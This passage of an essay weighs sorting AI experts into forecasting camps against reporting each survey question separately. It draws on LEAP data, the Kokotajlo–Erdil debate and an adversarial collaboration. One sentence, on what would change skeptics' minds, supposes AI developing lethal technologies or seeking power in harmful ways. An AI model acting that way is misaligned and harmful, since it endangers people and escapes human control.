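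Enthusiasts can be just as far from the typical expert. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI would almost certainly exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and he later agreed with a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030. That is slower than the recent trend of 6.8%, so the typical expert may have expected AI to have some effect, but a far smaller one than Musk did.

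Even people presented as opponents can hold similar views. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil agreed much more than he had expected. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil was the more sceptical of the two, but his median date for full automation, 2040, was still 76 years earlier than the date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

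### What typologies are good for

The reasons for keeping the camps are mostly practical. Camps are easier to remember than a table of separate percentages for every expert, and a reader new to the subject needs to know that some informed people think human-level AI is impossible while others expect it within a few years. Anyone putting together a balanced panel also needs a rough idea of the sides first.

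Grouping experts into camps can also show connections between their opinions that a list of answers would not. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. These starting points influenced many of their other answers. The two groups also wanted different evidence, which matters to anyone planning research to persuade both. Skeptics would have changed their minds most after seeing AI develop lethal technologies or seek power in harmful ways, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe.

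Camps may also exist as social groups, even if opinions vary smoothly. For both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative things they could learn was whether their own peers would change their minds. People who rely on each other's judgment in this way form a camp in an important sense, much as supporters of a political party do even if they disagree with each other about half of its policies.

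The alternative is to report each question separately, with its exact wording. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: that AI will soon automate its own improvement, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then transform the world very quickly. Each claim covers both what will happen and how quickly. A philosopher or an economist could agree with all three about what will happen without accepting any of the speeds, and a typology would probably call that person a skeptic. Separate questions would show both the agreement and the disagreement.

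This approach also has drawbacks. The choice of questions can favour one side as much as a label can. Separate totals also don't show which answers go together. If 51% of a group think AGI is inevitable and 76% doubt that scaling will produce it, the share who think both could be anything from 27% to 51%.

Publishing each person's full set of anonymous answers would solve this. With three possible answers to each of the five questions that opened this discussion, there are 243 possible combinations. If most experts gave one of the same four or five combinations, those would be the camps, and they would come from the data rather than being defined in advance. If the answers were spread over a hundred combinations, the labels would be only a rough guide to where someone stands. LEAP is well placed to find out because it already follows the same people over time.
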